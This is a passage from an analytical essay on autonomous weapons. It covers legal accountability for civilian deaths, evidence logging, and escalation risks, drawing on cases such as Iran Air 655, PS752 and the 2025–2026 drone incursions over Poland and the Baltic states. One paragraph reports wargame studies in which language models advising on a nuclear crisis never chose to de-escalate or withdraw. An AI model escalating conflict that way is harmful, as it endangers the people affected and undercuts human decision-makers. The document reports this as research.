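Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turns the gap into an argument against using autonomous weapons at all:

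1. A war is just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians.
2. The candidates are the programmers, the commander and the machine.
3. The programmers can't fairly answer for choices that they could neither predict nor control, or for limitations that they disclosed to the buyer.
4. The commander can't fairly answer for a choice that the machine really made.
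5. The machine can't answer either, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to bear the blame.

Sparrow's main example is an aircraft whose software knowingly bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own. Neither invented case resembles this, because the software in them misidentified a van and a plane. Sparrow concedes that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that may go astray. He accepts that accidents happen in war, but objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to answer for the deaths. His argument is therefore much stronger against future machines with something like judgement than against a drone with a classifier.

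### Known risks, shared blame and other complex weapons

Armed forces usually say that a commander who uses a weapon accepts its known risks, as an artillery commander accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow finds this reasonable for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but odd for one that its makers sell as smart enough to choose its own targets.

The reply works well in the van case. If the commander knew that about half of the flagged vehicles would be civilian, it would be easy to blame the commander. If the software were wrong only once in 1,000 attacks and the commander had good reason to launch, the driver's death might be nobody's fault. Better software can therefore widen the gap while making such deaths rarer. That makes the gap a weaker reason to ban a weapon, but the driver's family would still need an explanation and money to live on.

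Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that responsibility can be shared through the military chain of command. At the air base, the clerk, the officer, the people who wrote the guns' rules and those who tested the software might each bear some of it. This fairly describes most accidents, but each person's share may be so small that nobody faces consequences.

One person could instead agree beforehand to answer for the machine. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose making this a condition of holding a prestigious office, even if the person has no other connection to what the machine did. The families would then have someone to hold accountable. Such an agreement could justify a resignation more easily than a prison sentence, since criminal punishment normally requires fault. If the role fell to an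 officer who had only a few seconds to press a button, that officer would become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled.

Other philosophers doubt that autonomy creates any special gap in responsibility. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, by Michael Robillard, rejects Sparrow's argument as resting on an incoherent picture of the weapon, and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. It seems odd to suppose that a machine's decisions are real enough to relieve its commander of blame, but that the machine can't be responsible for them.

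Ordinary weapons also produce accidents with no single culprit. If the Iranian account of flight 752 is right, blame falls on the operator, on whoever moved the battery without realigning it, and on those who left the airspace open. But someone still chose to fire at that aircraft. When a drone searches for its own targets, no one makes that choice, so the responsibility gap is probably wider than for a missile battery with an operator, though not as wide as Sparrow's example suggests.

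### War crimes and the dispute over recklessness

International criminal law generally requires a war criminal to have acted wilfully. Someone who programs a drone to hunt civilians clearly meets this requirement. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) focuses on harder cases, in which a weapon does something that looks like a war crime but that nobody intended.

Much depends on whether recklessness counts as acting wilfully. The International Committee of the Red Cross's commentary includes it, and describes a reckless person as one who accepts that a result may happen without being certain of it. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar view. Both exclude ordinary carelessness. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, appears stricter. It requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. For a consequence,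 this means the accused meant to cause it or knew that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Judges at the court have generally read those words as requiring near certainty, but some lawyers argue that recklessness should be enough for particular crimes.

The commander in the van case knew that a drone had about a 51 per cent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle. That seems reckless, and Crootof says that a court could convict someone who recklessly sent a weapon into a city when the weapon couldn't tell lawful from unlawful targets. But 51 per cent falls short of the near certainty that would show knowledge. If the commander sent ten such drones and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would attack a civilian vehicle would be about 99.9 per cent. A prosecutor would therefore find it easier to prove knowledge against someone who ran a campaign than against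 someone who launched one drone.

Even if the commander knew that some vans would be hit, that might not be enough for a war crime. The crime of attacking civilians requires the attacker to direct the attack at them, and this commander meant to hit trucks. The Rome Statute separately covers attacks that the attacker knows will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, but its wording makes that crime hard to establish. The case would be weaker still if the commander had seen the 98 per cent accuracy figure from the front and assumed that it would hold in town, because that would be a careless mistake about base rates and probably not a war crime.

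Nobody in the air ambulance case seems to have acted wilfully. The clerk was careless and the officer was slow. The base commander might have been reckless if they left the guns on automatic knowing that civilian planes were using the airspace. National military law can punish lesser faults, such as neglect of duty, but the state that fired the guns usually decides whether to prosecute.

Tighter human control doesn't remove this obstacle. Crootof notes that a well-informed person may use a well-tested weapon that still causes unlawful harm. Investigators would then know who was in control, but a court still couldn't convict that person unless they had acted with intent or recklessness.

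### Command responsibility

A commander can also be criminally liable for failing to stop or punish a subordinate's crime. The prosecutor has to show that the subordinate committed a crime and that the commander had effective control over them, knew or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to act.

A drone doesn't fit this doctrine because it can't commit a crime or be punished, but the doctrine still applies to the people around it. If a drone crew committed war crimes by repeatedly launching at towns, and their colonel knew and did nothing, the colonel could be liable for the crew's crimes.

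Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's test, having "reason to know" requires information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". News of the dead van driver would be alarming enough. A commander who received it and kept sending the same drones into the same town would also find it much harder to deny personal recklessness. At the air base, wreckage would alert the commander within minutes, but the drone's video ended when the link failed, so its commander may never learn of the death. A force that learns little about its drones' mistakes is partly protected from liability for repeating them. This is one reason to doubt that criminal law is enough. Human Rights Watch goes further and concludes that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for the individuals involved.

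### Claims against states

Claims against a government avoid the problem of intent. A state is responsible for the acts of its own armed forces, and Nayak and colleagues point out that it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine carried them out. If a proxy group launched the drone, however, a claimant would have to show that the state had effective control over the operation. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has held that arming a group and choosing its targets are not enough.

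The state must also have broken a rule. In the van case, sending such inaccurate software into a crowded town looks like a failure to take feasible precautions. The state that fired on the air ambulance might argue that its crew had only a few seconds and made an honest mistake, though the undelivered flight plan would weaken that defence. A state found responsible owes reparation, which can include compensation and an apology.

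Finding a court is harder. The van driver's family can't sue at the ICJ, which hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Crootof counted 72 of 193 UN members that had accepted it in general terms as of 2016, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. If the drone had hit a foreign air ambulance, the aircraft's state might be able to bring a case under civil aviation treaties, which give the court jurisdiction over certain disputes between members, but no comparable treaty covers delivery vans.

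Iran took this path after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655. It first asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, for a condemnation, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*. Unhappy with the response, it sued at the ICJ in May 1989. A US Justice Department opinion, *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements With Foreign Countries*, records that Iran relied on the Chicago Convention and on the Montreal Convention, a 1971 treaty against attacks on civil aviation.

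The two governments settled in February 1996, more than seven years after the shootdown. Under the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States paid $131.8 million for this and other disputes, including $61.8 million for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims. The agreement mentions America's "deep regret" but, by its terms, sets no legal precedent. Briscoe's *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet* reports the State Department's assurance that no American money would go to the Iranian government. According to Crootof, the United States never admitted fault, and no one on the ship or in the Navy was publicly punished.

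In April 2023 an Iranian military court sentenced the commander of the missile unit that shot down flight 752 to 13 years in prison, and nine others to between one and three years. Many relatives of the victims rejected the trial, believing it protected more senior people. An Ontario court had already awarded C$107 million to relatives of six victims, but such awards are difficult to collect from a foreign state.

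Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom sued Iran at the ICJ in July 2023 under the Montreal Convention. They also brought a complaint to ICAO under the Chicago Convention in January 2024. Iran disputed ICAO's jurisdiction, lost in March 2025 and appealed to the ICJ.

These were airliners full of identified passengers, and governments were willing to pursue the claims for years. A government is much less likely to do that for one van driver, and may not do it at all if its own guns killed its own citizens.

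### Claims against manufacturers

Relatives of people killed on flight 655 also sued in the United States. The defendants in *Nejad v. United States* (1989) were the government and 12 defence contractors, including suppliers of the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the plaintiffs sued companies including General Electric and RCA. They claimed that the Navy had operated the ship negligently and that Aegis had design defects. The Ninth Circuit rejected both claims because American law bars claims arising from the military's combat activities in wartime.

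The design claim also depended on a disputed fact. Crootof writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner as an F-14 fighter, but the Navy's inquiry attributed the mistake to the crew. If the inquiry is right, the designers could more plausibly be faulted for the ship's altitude display.

Contractors have a further defence under the Supreme Court's *Boyle* decision, which the Congressional Research Service explains in *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*. This defence can protect a company if the government approved reasonably precise specifications and the equipment met them. Courts disagree about how far the combat exception extends to contractors.

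Suppose an army had ordered software that wrongly flags no more than 2 per cent of civilian vehicles, and the drone's software met that standard. Hitting the van would then be consistent with the contract, so the maker could argue that the army chose the acceptable error rate and decided to use the drone in a town. If the army had since retrained the software, the maker could also say it was no longer the product it had sold. The maker of the air base's guns could make the same arguments. The van driver's family would probably also have to sue in a foreign country, possibly the one that launched the drone.

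### War torts

Crootof thinks that lawyers have concentrated too much on finding a criminal. In domestic law, a factory can owe money for an accident even if nobody there committed a crime. Similarly, under her proposed "war torts", a state that fields autonomous weapons would have to pay for serious violations of the law of armed conflict that those weapons cause, even if nobody could show that any individual was at fault.

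This is strict liability, which domestic law often applies to dangerous but lawful activities. An army can avoid paying under a negligence rule by showing that it took reasonable care. Strict liability removes that defence, which gives the army a reason to take more care and to use the weapon less often. Crootof would let the state reduce or avoid payment if it could prove that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk. She suggests a special tribunal, with independent representatives who could bring claims for people who lack the money or government support to do so.

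The flight 655 settlement, about $249,000 for each Iranian victim, gives a rough idea of the incentives. At that rate, a drone with a 51 per cent chance of killing one person in a civilian vehicle would cost its army about $127,000 per attack in expected compensation, assuming that every such death counted as a violation. If the base's guns shot down a plane with four people aboard once in every 1,000 engagements, the expected cost would be about $1,000 per engagement. The rule would therefore strongly discourage the searching drone and barely affect the guns, even though it doesn't distinguish between attack and defence. If the guns were near an airport and shot down a plane carrying 180 people equally often, the expected cost would rise to about $45,000 per engagement.

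The 2016 proposal might not cover the air ambulance if a court found that the crew had made an honest and lawful mistake. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) would cover such cases by making states pay for civilian harm from lawful acts as well as unlawful ones. This would also remove an incentive to deny that a weapon had acted autonomously. If strict liability applied only to autonomous weapons, a government could try to avoid it by claiming that a pilot had chosen the van, and the family might be unable to prove otherwise.

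States may resist open-ended liability, and some critics will object to treating civilian deaths as a routine expense. Crootof replies that war torts would supplement criminal law, not replace it. She also thinks governments mind blame more than payment. The United States offered compensation soon after shooting down flight 655, and between 2001 and the spring of 2007 it paid about $32 million to civilians harmed in Afghanistan and Iraq or to their families. But a government can stop making voluntary payments whenever it likes, and families have no right to demand them.

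### Where the human decision lies in a swarm

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with roughly 100 drones smuggled close to their targets. Each drone reportedly had its own pilot, so investigators could in principle question the pilot about each strike. In a post for the Lieber Institute, Burak Oktenli uses this operation to introduce the harder question of who decided when the drones themselves combine their readings into an attack. He describes three patterns.

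**Every member has to agree.** A small group attacks only if each drone's threshold for a target is met. Oktenli considers this the easiest pattern to trace, because the early Ukrainian teams that resembled it left a record of individual human confirmations. But if software confirms the target, the record contains several machine scores and no human decision about it. The human decision then lies with whoever set the thresholds and launched the group.

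The people who plan an operation with a large group of drones decide on the overall plan and the acceptable losses. They expect to lose many drones and count the operation as a success if enough of them reach their targets. Investigators cannot tell from a single drone's record whether the operation was lawful, so they have to reconstruct what the whole group did.

When one drone coordinates a group and the others adopt its decision, the human decision lies with the person who set the lead drone's parameters. That person is easy to identify, but it is fair to blame them only if they understood what the other drones would do.

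The patterns also produce different errors. Suppose each drone wrongly flags a civilian van 2 per cent of the time. If three drones had to agree and their errors were independent, they would attack a given van about 8 times in a million. If they ran the same software, the rate could be close to 2 per cent. If ten drones each assessed a different van and acted alone, the chance that at least one would attack a van would be about 18 per cent. If one leader drone decided for the group, the chance of attacking a given van would be 2 per cent, but several drones might then hit it.

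Engineers and commanders choose the pattern long before the flight. Oktenli argues that an investigator can't later find a human decision that the design never required. The same is true of a group of interceptors that divides incoming drones among its members. A wrong choice matters less if every aircraft in the sky is a hostile drone, but if one is an air ambulance, the investigator faces the same problem.

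### What a log can prove

Oktenli wants every autonomous weapon to keep a tamper-evident log, a record that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. It should show:

- whether the sensors agreed;
- how probable the software thought it was that the object was a valid target;
- which features led to that result;
- when each step took place;
- whether the software changed its assessment before settling on an answer.

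An investigator would also need the software version, the weapon's settings, and the names of the people who approved them.

A common way to make tampering with a log detectable is to give each entry a short digital fingerprint, calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later changes a recorded probability from 60 to 95 per cent, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do those that follow. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate the fingerprints, so someone outside the unit should hold a copy of the latest one.

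Such a log can prove that the software recorded a 95 per cent probability that the van was a military truck, but not that this identification was correct. It also wouldn't reveal that an enemy had gradually corrupted the swarm's data, a danger Oktenli warns about.

Unintentional faults cause the same problem. A log from the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado could have shown that the jet didn't answer the coded query, but not why. If the Iranian account of flight 752 is right, a log from the battery that shot it down would have accurately recorded bearings that were themselves wrong. Investigators therefore need evidence from outside the weapon as well, such as calibration records, raw images and tracks from another radar.

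### Evidence from a fixed site and from a lost drone

The investigator of the air ambulance would probably have far more to work with than the investigator of the van.

| Evidence | Guns at a fixed air base | Strike drone out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and settings | Records at the base and its headquarters | Launch records, if the unit kept them |
| Sensor data | Stored copies, perhaps with tracks from nearby radars | Usually lost in the explosion |
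| Witnesses | The officer and crew | Only people near the impact, since the crew saw nothing after the link failed |
| Chance to intervene | Times of warnings and button presses | No chance after the link failed |
| Wreckage | The victims' aircraft, often within reach | Fragments, often on enemy territory |
| Who holds most of it | The state that fired | The state that was attacked |

Recorded data can correct what people remember, as it did after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655. But the state that fired usually controls the records from a fixed site and may withhold them.

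If a drone is lost, there may be no evidence, which makes violations easier to deny, as Gerald Mako warns in Small Wars Journal. Even if investigators recover the drone's computer, they may be unable to read it. The one from Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, but armies have good reason to encrypt them, since an enemy could otherwise learn how to fool the software. Encryption would also prevent investigators from reading the computer to establish why the drone attacked, unless the army that launched it gave them the key.

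Most of these differences come from whether the weapon stays in one place and in contact with its crew. An interceptor that loses its link and explodes over a forest may leave as little evidence as the strike drone. A strike drone on a fibre-optic cable can send its crew video until impact, which they can store.

One remedy is to put the burden of proof on the state, as Nayak and colleagues propose in treaty language for autonomous cyber weapons. The state that authorised the weapon would be responsible for the harm unless it could show both that human control had met a set standard and that the weapon had acted outside its programmed limits. Applied to drones, this rule would give armies a reason to keep better records. However, it could excuse a state whose well-supervised weapon malfunctioned, a case in which victims particularly need compensation.

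Armies can also keep a record that doesn't depend on recovering the drone. Before each launch, the unit could store the software version, target class, confidence threshold, search area, time limit and civilian risk estimate, along with the name of the person who approved them, and send a digital fingerprint of the file to an outside body. Investigators could then learn from the file who had sent a drone into a town with software that was wrong about half the time, though not what the drone saw before it hit the van.

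## How autonomous defence and autonomous attack affect escalation

When a foreign drone kills people, the victims' government may have to decide how to respond long before investigators know who sent the drone or why it hit that spot. The government could retaliate against the wrong country, or for something nobody intended. Autonomous weapons could widen a conflict by making it advantageous to strike first, by causing accidents that the other side misreads, or by reacting to each other faster than leaders can stop them. Defensive weapons can contribute to all of these risks, although usually in different ways from strike drones.

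### When it pays to strike first

Suppose a government fears an attack but isn't sure that one is coming. If it strikes first and no attack was coming, it has started an unnecessary war, at a cost C. If it waits and the attack comes, it suffers an added loss D from being struck first. With p as the probability of attack, striking first costs (1 − p) × C on average and waiting costs p × D. Striking first therefore pays when:

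p > C / (C + D)

If C and D are both 100, the threshold is 0.50. If the government buys guns and interceptors that halve D to 50, the threshold rises to 0.67, so the government can wait through a more alarming crisis without attacking. But the same defences would also protect it from retaliation if it started the war itself. If they halve C too, the threshold falls back to 0.50, and the government is no more willing to wait than it was before.

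A defence can even make a first strike more tempting, because one that a full raid would overwhelm may easily cope with whatever the enemy has left after a surprise attack. Suppose the enemy has 400 strike drones, and a first strike would destroy 300 of them on the ground, leaving 100. Each drone that gets through counts as one unit of loss, and the other harm from an unnecessary war counts as 200 units.

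| Drones the shield can stop | Get through if the enemy strikes first | Get through if the government strikes first | C | D | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 100 | 300 | 300 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 300 | 0 | 200 | 300 | 0.40 |
| 350 | 50 | 0 | 200 | 50 | 0.80 |

In this invented case, the small shield lowers the threshold and the large one raises it a lot. So a neighbour has some reason to worry when a state with a large strike force adds a modest shield. That worry can make the crisis worse, because each side's estimate of p depends partly on how tempted it thinks the other side is.

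Autonomy can change both C and D. If each strike drone no longer needs its own pilot, a surprise attack can be much larger, and the attacker still loses no crews. Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airbases reportedly needed a pilot for each drone. If fear of a larger raid raised D from 100 to 300, with C still at 100, the threshold would fall from 0.50 to 0.25. Automatic guns at the airbases would raise the threshold again, since they can respond at any hour with little warning.

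Autonomous strike drones could also reduce the pressure to strike early in a crisis. A commander whose drones all depend on radio links may fear that jamming will disable them in the first hour of a war, and so want to use them before then. Drones that work without a link remove that reason to hurry, though nobody can call them back if the crisis ends while they are in the air.

### Telling defensive weapons from offensive ones

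The political scientist Robert Jervis studied how steps that make one state safer can make its neighbours feel less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he asked whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. States are safest when defence has the advantage and they can tell the difference, because each can then protect itself without alarming the others. They are in most danger when attack has the advantage and they cannot tell the weapons apart.

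Jervis asked whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The air base's guns are easy to identify as defensive because they are fixed in place and have a short range, so a neighbour can see from a satellite picture that they don't threaten its cities. Interceptor drones are harder to classify, since some could also dive into a lorry. A neighbour can estimate an interceptor's range and payload from its size, but it can't see whether the software accepts lorries as targets, and an update could change that overnight. It also can't see whether a gun is in automatic mode.

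The balance between attack and defence keeps shifting. At the kill rate Ukraine reported for February 2026, the interceptors needed to destroy one Shahed cost $12,000 to $20,000, well below the Shahed's own price, though that figure excludes radars and crews. Jet-powered drones have since made interception harder.

Even a shield that everyone recognises as defensive can embolden its owner, as the 100-drone shield in the table does. A neighbour therefore learns more by asking Jervis's question about a state's whole arsenal than about a single weapon.

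### Accidents and exchanges too fast to stop

Strategists call escalation accidental when it results from an event nobody intended, such as a mistaken shootdown. They call it inadvertent when someone acts on purpose but doesn't expect the other side to treat the act as a serious step.

The danger of an accident depends on how leaders interpret it. Suppose they think there is a 5 per cent chance that their neighbour is about to attack, and then a drone crosses the border. If such a crossing is twice as likely when an attack is coming as when one is not, the chance rises to about 10 per cent. If it is ten times as likely, the chance rises to about 34 per cent, which is above a threshold of 25 per cent but below one of 50 per cent. The same stray drone could therefore cause a war between two states that both expect to lose heavily from waiting, but be only a nuisance if both had good defences.

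Some analysts also fear a "flash war", in which automated forces fight before anyone has decided to. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises this argument, including the claim that the speed of autonomous weapons could lead to inadvertent escalation. In Small Wars Journal, Gerald Mako suggests that if one side fields swarms that attack without human approval, others will feel compelled to automate their defences, which increases the risk of what he calls a "flash crash" on the battlefield. The term comes from stock markets, where trading programs reacting to one another have sent prices tumbling within minutes.

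Such an exchange dies out if each shot provokes, on average, less than one new shot. If the average is above one, the exchange grows until somebody stops it or runs out of weapons. The guns at the air base destroy a drone without sending anything across the border, so the other side's software usually has nothing to respond to. An automatic counterstrike on the people who launched the drone sends weapons across the border, and the other side's software can respond to those.

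Interceptor drones can cause escalation even if both sides use them only for defence. Two hostile states might each automatically launch two interceptors at every unknown drone approaching their border. A stray drone would then trigger two interceptors. The other side's software would classify them as an attack and launch four, which would trigger eight in return. At one minute a round, the sixth round would put 64 interceptors in the air, although neither side had launched a strike drone.

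There is no public record of an exchange like this, and software that recognised the other side's interceptors could prevent one. Such an exchange might not kill anyone. But each government would learn of an air battle on its border before it learned how the battle started, and each might believe that it had only defended itself.

### What wargames have found

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 study by the American research organisation RAND, was based on a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia. According to an article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, China, the United States and American allies all had large numbers of autonomous systems in the game. Japan and the United States held an exercise near the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched.

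Other moves led to escalation in the wargame. China's decision-support software directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, which bewildered the American players. After the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths, and China fired missiles at their fleets.

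RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. But speed has little visible role in the events described above, which seem to have resulted more from confusion about what the blockade meant and a belief that sinking uncrewed ships was low-risk. One game with one set of players can show that such a chain of events is plausible, but not how likely it is.

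In RAND's comparison of the two sides, escalation was less likely and mistakes had less serious consequences when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting. The risk was highest when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire. By this reasoning, the air base's guns are fairly safe because their targets are uncrewed, and would be much less safe if they could fire at piloted aircraft. The Sasakawa article also treats automatic air defence as less worrying than most machine-speed weapons, partly because a crew can supervise it and step in. Both arguments depend on features that defence often has, not on the defensive role itself.

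In the article's interpretation, Japan and the United States lost the initiative to China because they kept people in charge. According to RAND's summary, players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, and machines will probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested more directly whether it matters that a drone has nobody aboard. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and told each that the fictional country of Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and, for the other three, a crewed plane whose four occupants had all died. The scenarios were otherwise the same, and each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

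All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams proposing strikes would be the same three that lost a crew was 1 in 35. Some players joked about the drone, and one team agreed that it was "not going to war over a Predator". The teams that lost a drone still wanted to deter further attacks, so they proposed protests, sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force.

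Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers using a similar scenario. They also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had survived, so deaths can't explain the whole difference.

These drones were remotely piloted, and the players were all responding to a loss. The results don't show how people would react if an autonomous drone had killed someone, or whether they would believe a government that blamed its software. The players also didn't face a live opponent. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if a state keeps losing drones and can no longer do its job without them.

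Even with milder responses, war can become more likely overall if confrontations become frequent enough. Lin-Greenberg's *The Remote Revolution* (2025) argues that drones make confrontations more frequent but each one less likely to escalate. If drones tripled the number of confrontations and halved the chance that each one became a war, the expected number of wars would rise by half. In another of his wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone than a crewed aircraft, presumably because they expected little retaliation.

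Recent experiments with language models concern the advice that leaders might get rather than the drones, and their results conflict. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) describes a 2026 study by Kenneth Payne in which three models played out a nuclear crisis and none ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* describes a December 2024 wargame on Taiwan in which people kept escalating while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. Different models, prompts and scenarios could easily explain the difference, and neither result is much evidence of how a gun's targeting software would behave.

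A RAND study for the US Air Force found that when deterrence fails, a single technology is typically an enabler rather than the main cause, and that the danger is greatest when several technologies together worsen an existing problem.

### Incidents over Iran and Poland

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone worth about $130 million. The two governments disagreed about whose airspace it was in. President Trump tweeted the next day that he had called off retaliatory strikes ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that about 150 people might die. The United States used a cyberattack instead. "We had nobody in the drone," Trump said, adding that a person aboard would have made a big difference. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) likewise attributes the restraint to the aircraft being a drone.

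The case fits Lin-Greenberg's findings well, but it also shows how close the United States came to striking. A person had time to ask how many people would die and change his mind, which an automatic response would not have allowed. A rough comparison comes from 2015, when Russia publicly ignored the loss of a drone that Turkey shot down in October, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the following month.

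The drones that entered Poland in September 2025 tested restraint on a larger scale. Poland counted 19 breaches of its airspace in one night, according to Mint's *NATO Jet Downs Drone as Concerns Grow Over Russia Threat*. Authorities closed major airports, and NATO forces shot down Russian drones over a member state for the first time. Polish leaders said the country was closer to open conflict than at any time since the Second World War. Poland asked its allies for consultations but didn't strike Russia.

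It remains disputed whether Russia sent the drones into Poland on purpose. No public evidence suggests that the drones selected Polish targets autonomously. Long-range drones usually fly to coordinates entered before launch, so a deliberate order, a typing error or jamming can send one across a border without any autonomy in target selection.

### Stray drones in the Baltic states

During 2026, drones repeatedly entered the airspace of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania while Ukraine was attacking Russian ports nearby. In March, one hit a power station in Estonia. In early May, two drones damaged empty storage tanks at an oil depot in Rēzekne, Latvia, and the political dispute that followed brought down the government.

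On 19 May a Romanian fighter on a NATO mission shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia, as Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026) reports. Ukraine apologised the same day and blamed Russian electronic warfare. In June a French jet shot down another drone over Latvia, according to The Insider's *NATO forces shoot down drone over Latvia for the first time*, and in August an Italian jet did the same. By then such incursions were happening almost weekly, according to Mint.

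Drone incursions continued into late autumn. On the night of 10 to 11 November, NATO jets tracked a drone that had entered Lithuania from Belarus, held their fire near Kaunas, then tried twice to shoot it down and failed. Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026) reports that searchers found the remains of one missile in the Biržai district. On 27 November an unidentified drone briefly entered Latvia, according to a Reuters report in Daily Maverick's *Drone briefly violates Latvian airspace, Latvian armed forces say* (2026). The Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, citing AFP, reported that Latvian forces launched an interceptor drone and NATO scrambled jets.

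None of these reports blames software for choosing a target. Officials mostly blame Russian jamming and spoofing (false satellite signals). Affected drones drift with the wind or follow default flight paths, according to Mint. Latvia also blamed electronic warfare for the August incursion, according to an AFP report in Gulf News, *NATO jets shoot down drone over eastern Latvian airspace*. The causes of the November cases are less certain. A Lithuanian officer said only that the drone might have gone astray during a large Ukrainian attack on Russia, and Latvia didn't identify the origin of the 27 November drone.

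Baltic and Ukrainian officials have an interest in blaming Russia, but Ukraine's embarrassing admission that several of the drones were its own makes their account more believable.

More autonomy could make such incidents either rarer or worse. A drone that navigates by comparing the ground with stored pictures is harder to spoof, so it should stray less. But if a drone that searches for fuel tanks strayed into Estonia, it might find and attack some there. The drones that hit Rēzekne injured nobody, but the outcome could have been much worse if they had been searching for targets.

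Russia has used the incidents to threaten its neighbours. On the day of the Estonian shootdown, its UN ambassador claimed that Ukraine planned to launch drones from Latvia, and warned that NATO membership would not protect the Baltic states from retaliation. Latvia's envoy called the claim "pure fiction", according to Anews' *Russia warns Latvia against letting Ukraine launch drones, threatens retaliation* (2026). Xinhua's *Russia warns Baltic states of opening territory for strikes on Russia* (2026) reports that a Russian deputy foreign minister said in July that the Baltic states were "playing with fire" by letting Ukraine use their territory, which they deny doing.

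None of these reports describes a Russian strike on a Baltic state in response. That is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence that drones restrain escalation, because NATO pilots were mostly shooting down drones that belonged to a friendly country and had killed nobody. Each stray drone should cause less alarm as such incidents become more common, but a deliberate probe also becomes easier to pass off as an accident. Mint reports that Baltic officials worry that Russia could stage an attack with captured Ukrainian drones.

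### Boundaries, approval, hotlines and notices

After the May shootdown, Estonia's defence minister said he had told Ukraine to send its drones "as far from NATO territory as possible", according to KURV's *Europe Faces Stray Ukrainian Drones As Kyiv Targets Russian Oil Exports*. Keeping that distance makes it harder to strike the Russian ports of Ust-Luga and Primorsk, which lie close to Estonia and Finland. A modest buffer also leaves little time to react, since even a conventional Shahed crosses 20 kilometres in about five minutes.

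Engineers can program a drone to turn back at a boundary, but spoofed navigation signals can give it a false position. Unless the drone has a second way to find its position, the limit is least reliable under the same conditions that send drones astray. The limit is much easier to enforce on a fixed gun, because mechanical stops can keep it from pointing across a border.

Another remedy is to require a person to approve any fire that may cross a border. This would have changed little in the Baltic cases, because people were already making the decisions. The drone entered Estonian airspace at around noon, and the pilot shot it down at 12:14 after the military had watched it approach. Latvia's defence minister said that authorities had assessed the danger to people and infrastructure before the June shootdown. A massed raid allows less time, but the base's guns could still fire automatically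 at uncrewed targets inside their own airspace.

This rule would restrict attackers more than defenders, since most strike drones are meant to cross a border or a front line. But it would also stop an automatic counterstrike and keep interceptors from chasing a drone into the next country, so it would have prevented the imagined exchange of interceptors. Its weakness is that the other side can't easily check whether a person approved a shot.

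Hotlines help governments clear up misreadings of an incident. Ukraine's apology to Estonia, which came within hours, had much the same effect. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 deal in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea. Such an agreement could specify how closely drones may approach a foreign ship, and whom to call when one malfunctions. The article regards measures like this as only a partial remedy. They depend on both sides wanting to avoid an accidental war, and a government that wants a pretext can ignore the other side's explanation.

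A phone call is also too slow for the imagined exchange, in which the number of interceptors doubled every minute. A cap on automatic launches would work faster. If each side's software had to stop after ten launches until a person renewed its permission, the exchange would end in the fourth round with 20 interceptors used. A real saturation attack would require a much higher cap, so commanders would want to be able to raise it quickly, and they might do so in a crisis, just when the lower cap was most useful.

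Governments can also give notice beforehand. A defender can announce that automatic guns will operate around a base between certain hours, much as aviation authorities already publish airspace closures. The defender would lose little, because the enemy knows where the base is, and the notice would warn off the crewed aircraft whose loss would be most likely to cause retaliation. Ukraine can't announce the route of a strike on Primorsk without helping Russia stop it. It could privately tell Estonia and Finland shortly before the drones arrive, but Russia might treat the warning as evidence that the two countries were taking part.

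## How national policies and treaty talks separate defence from attack

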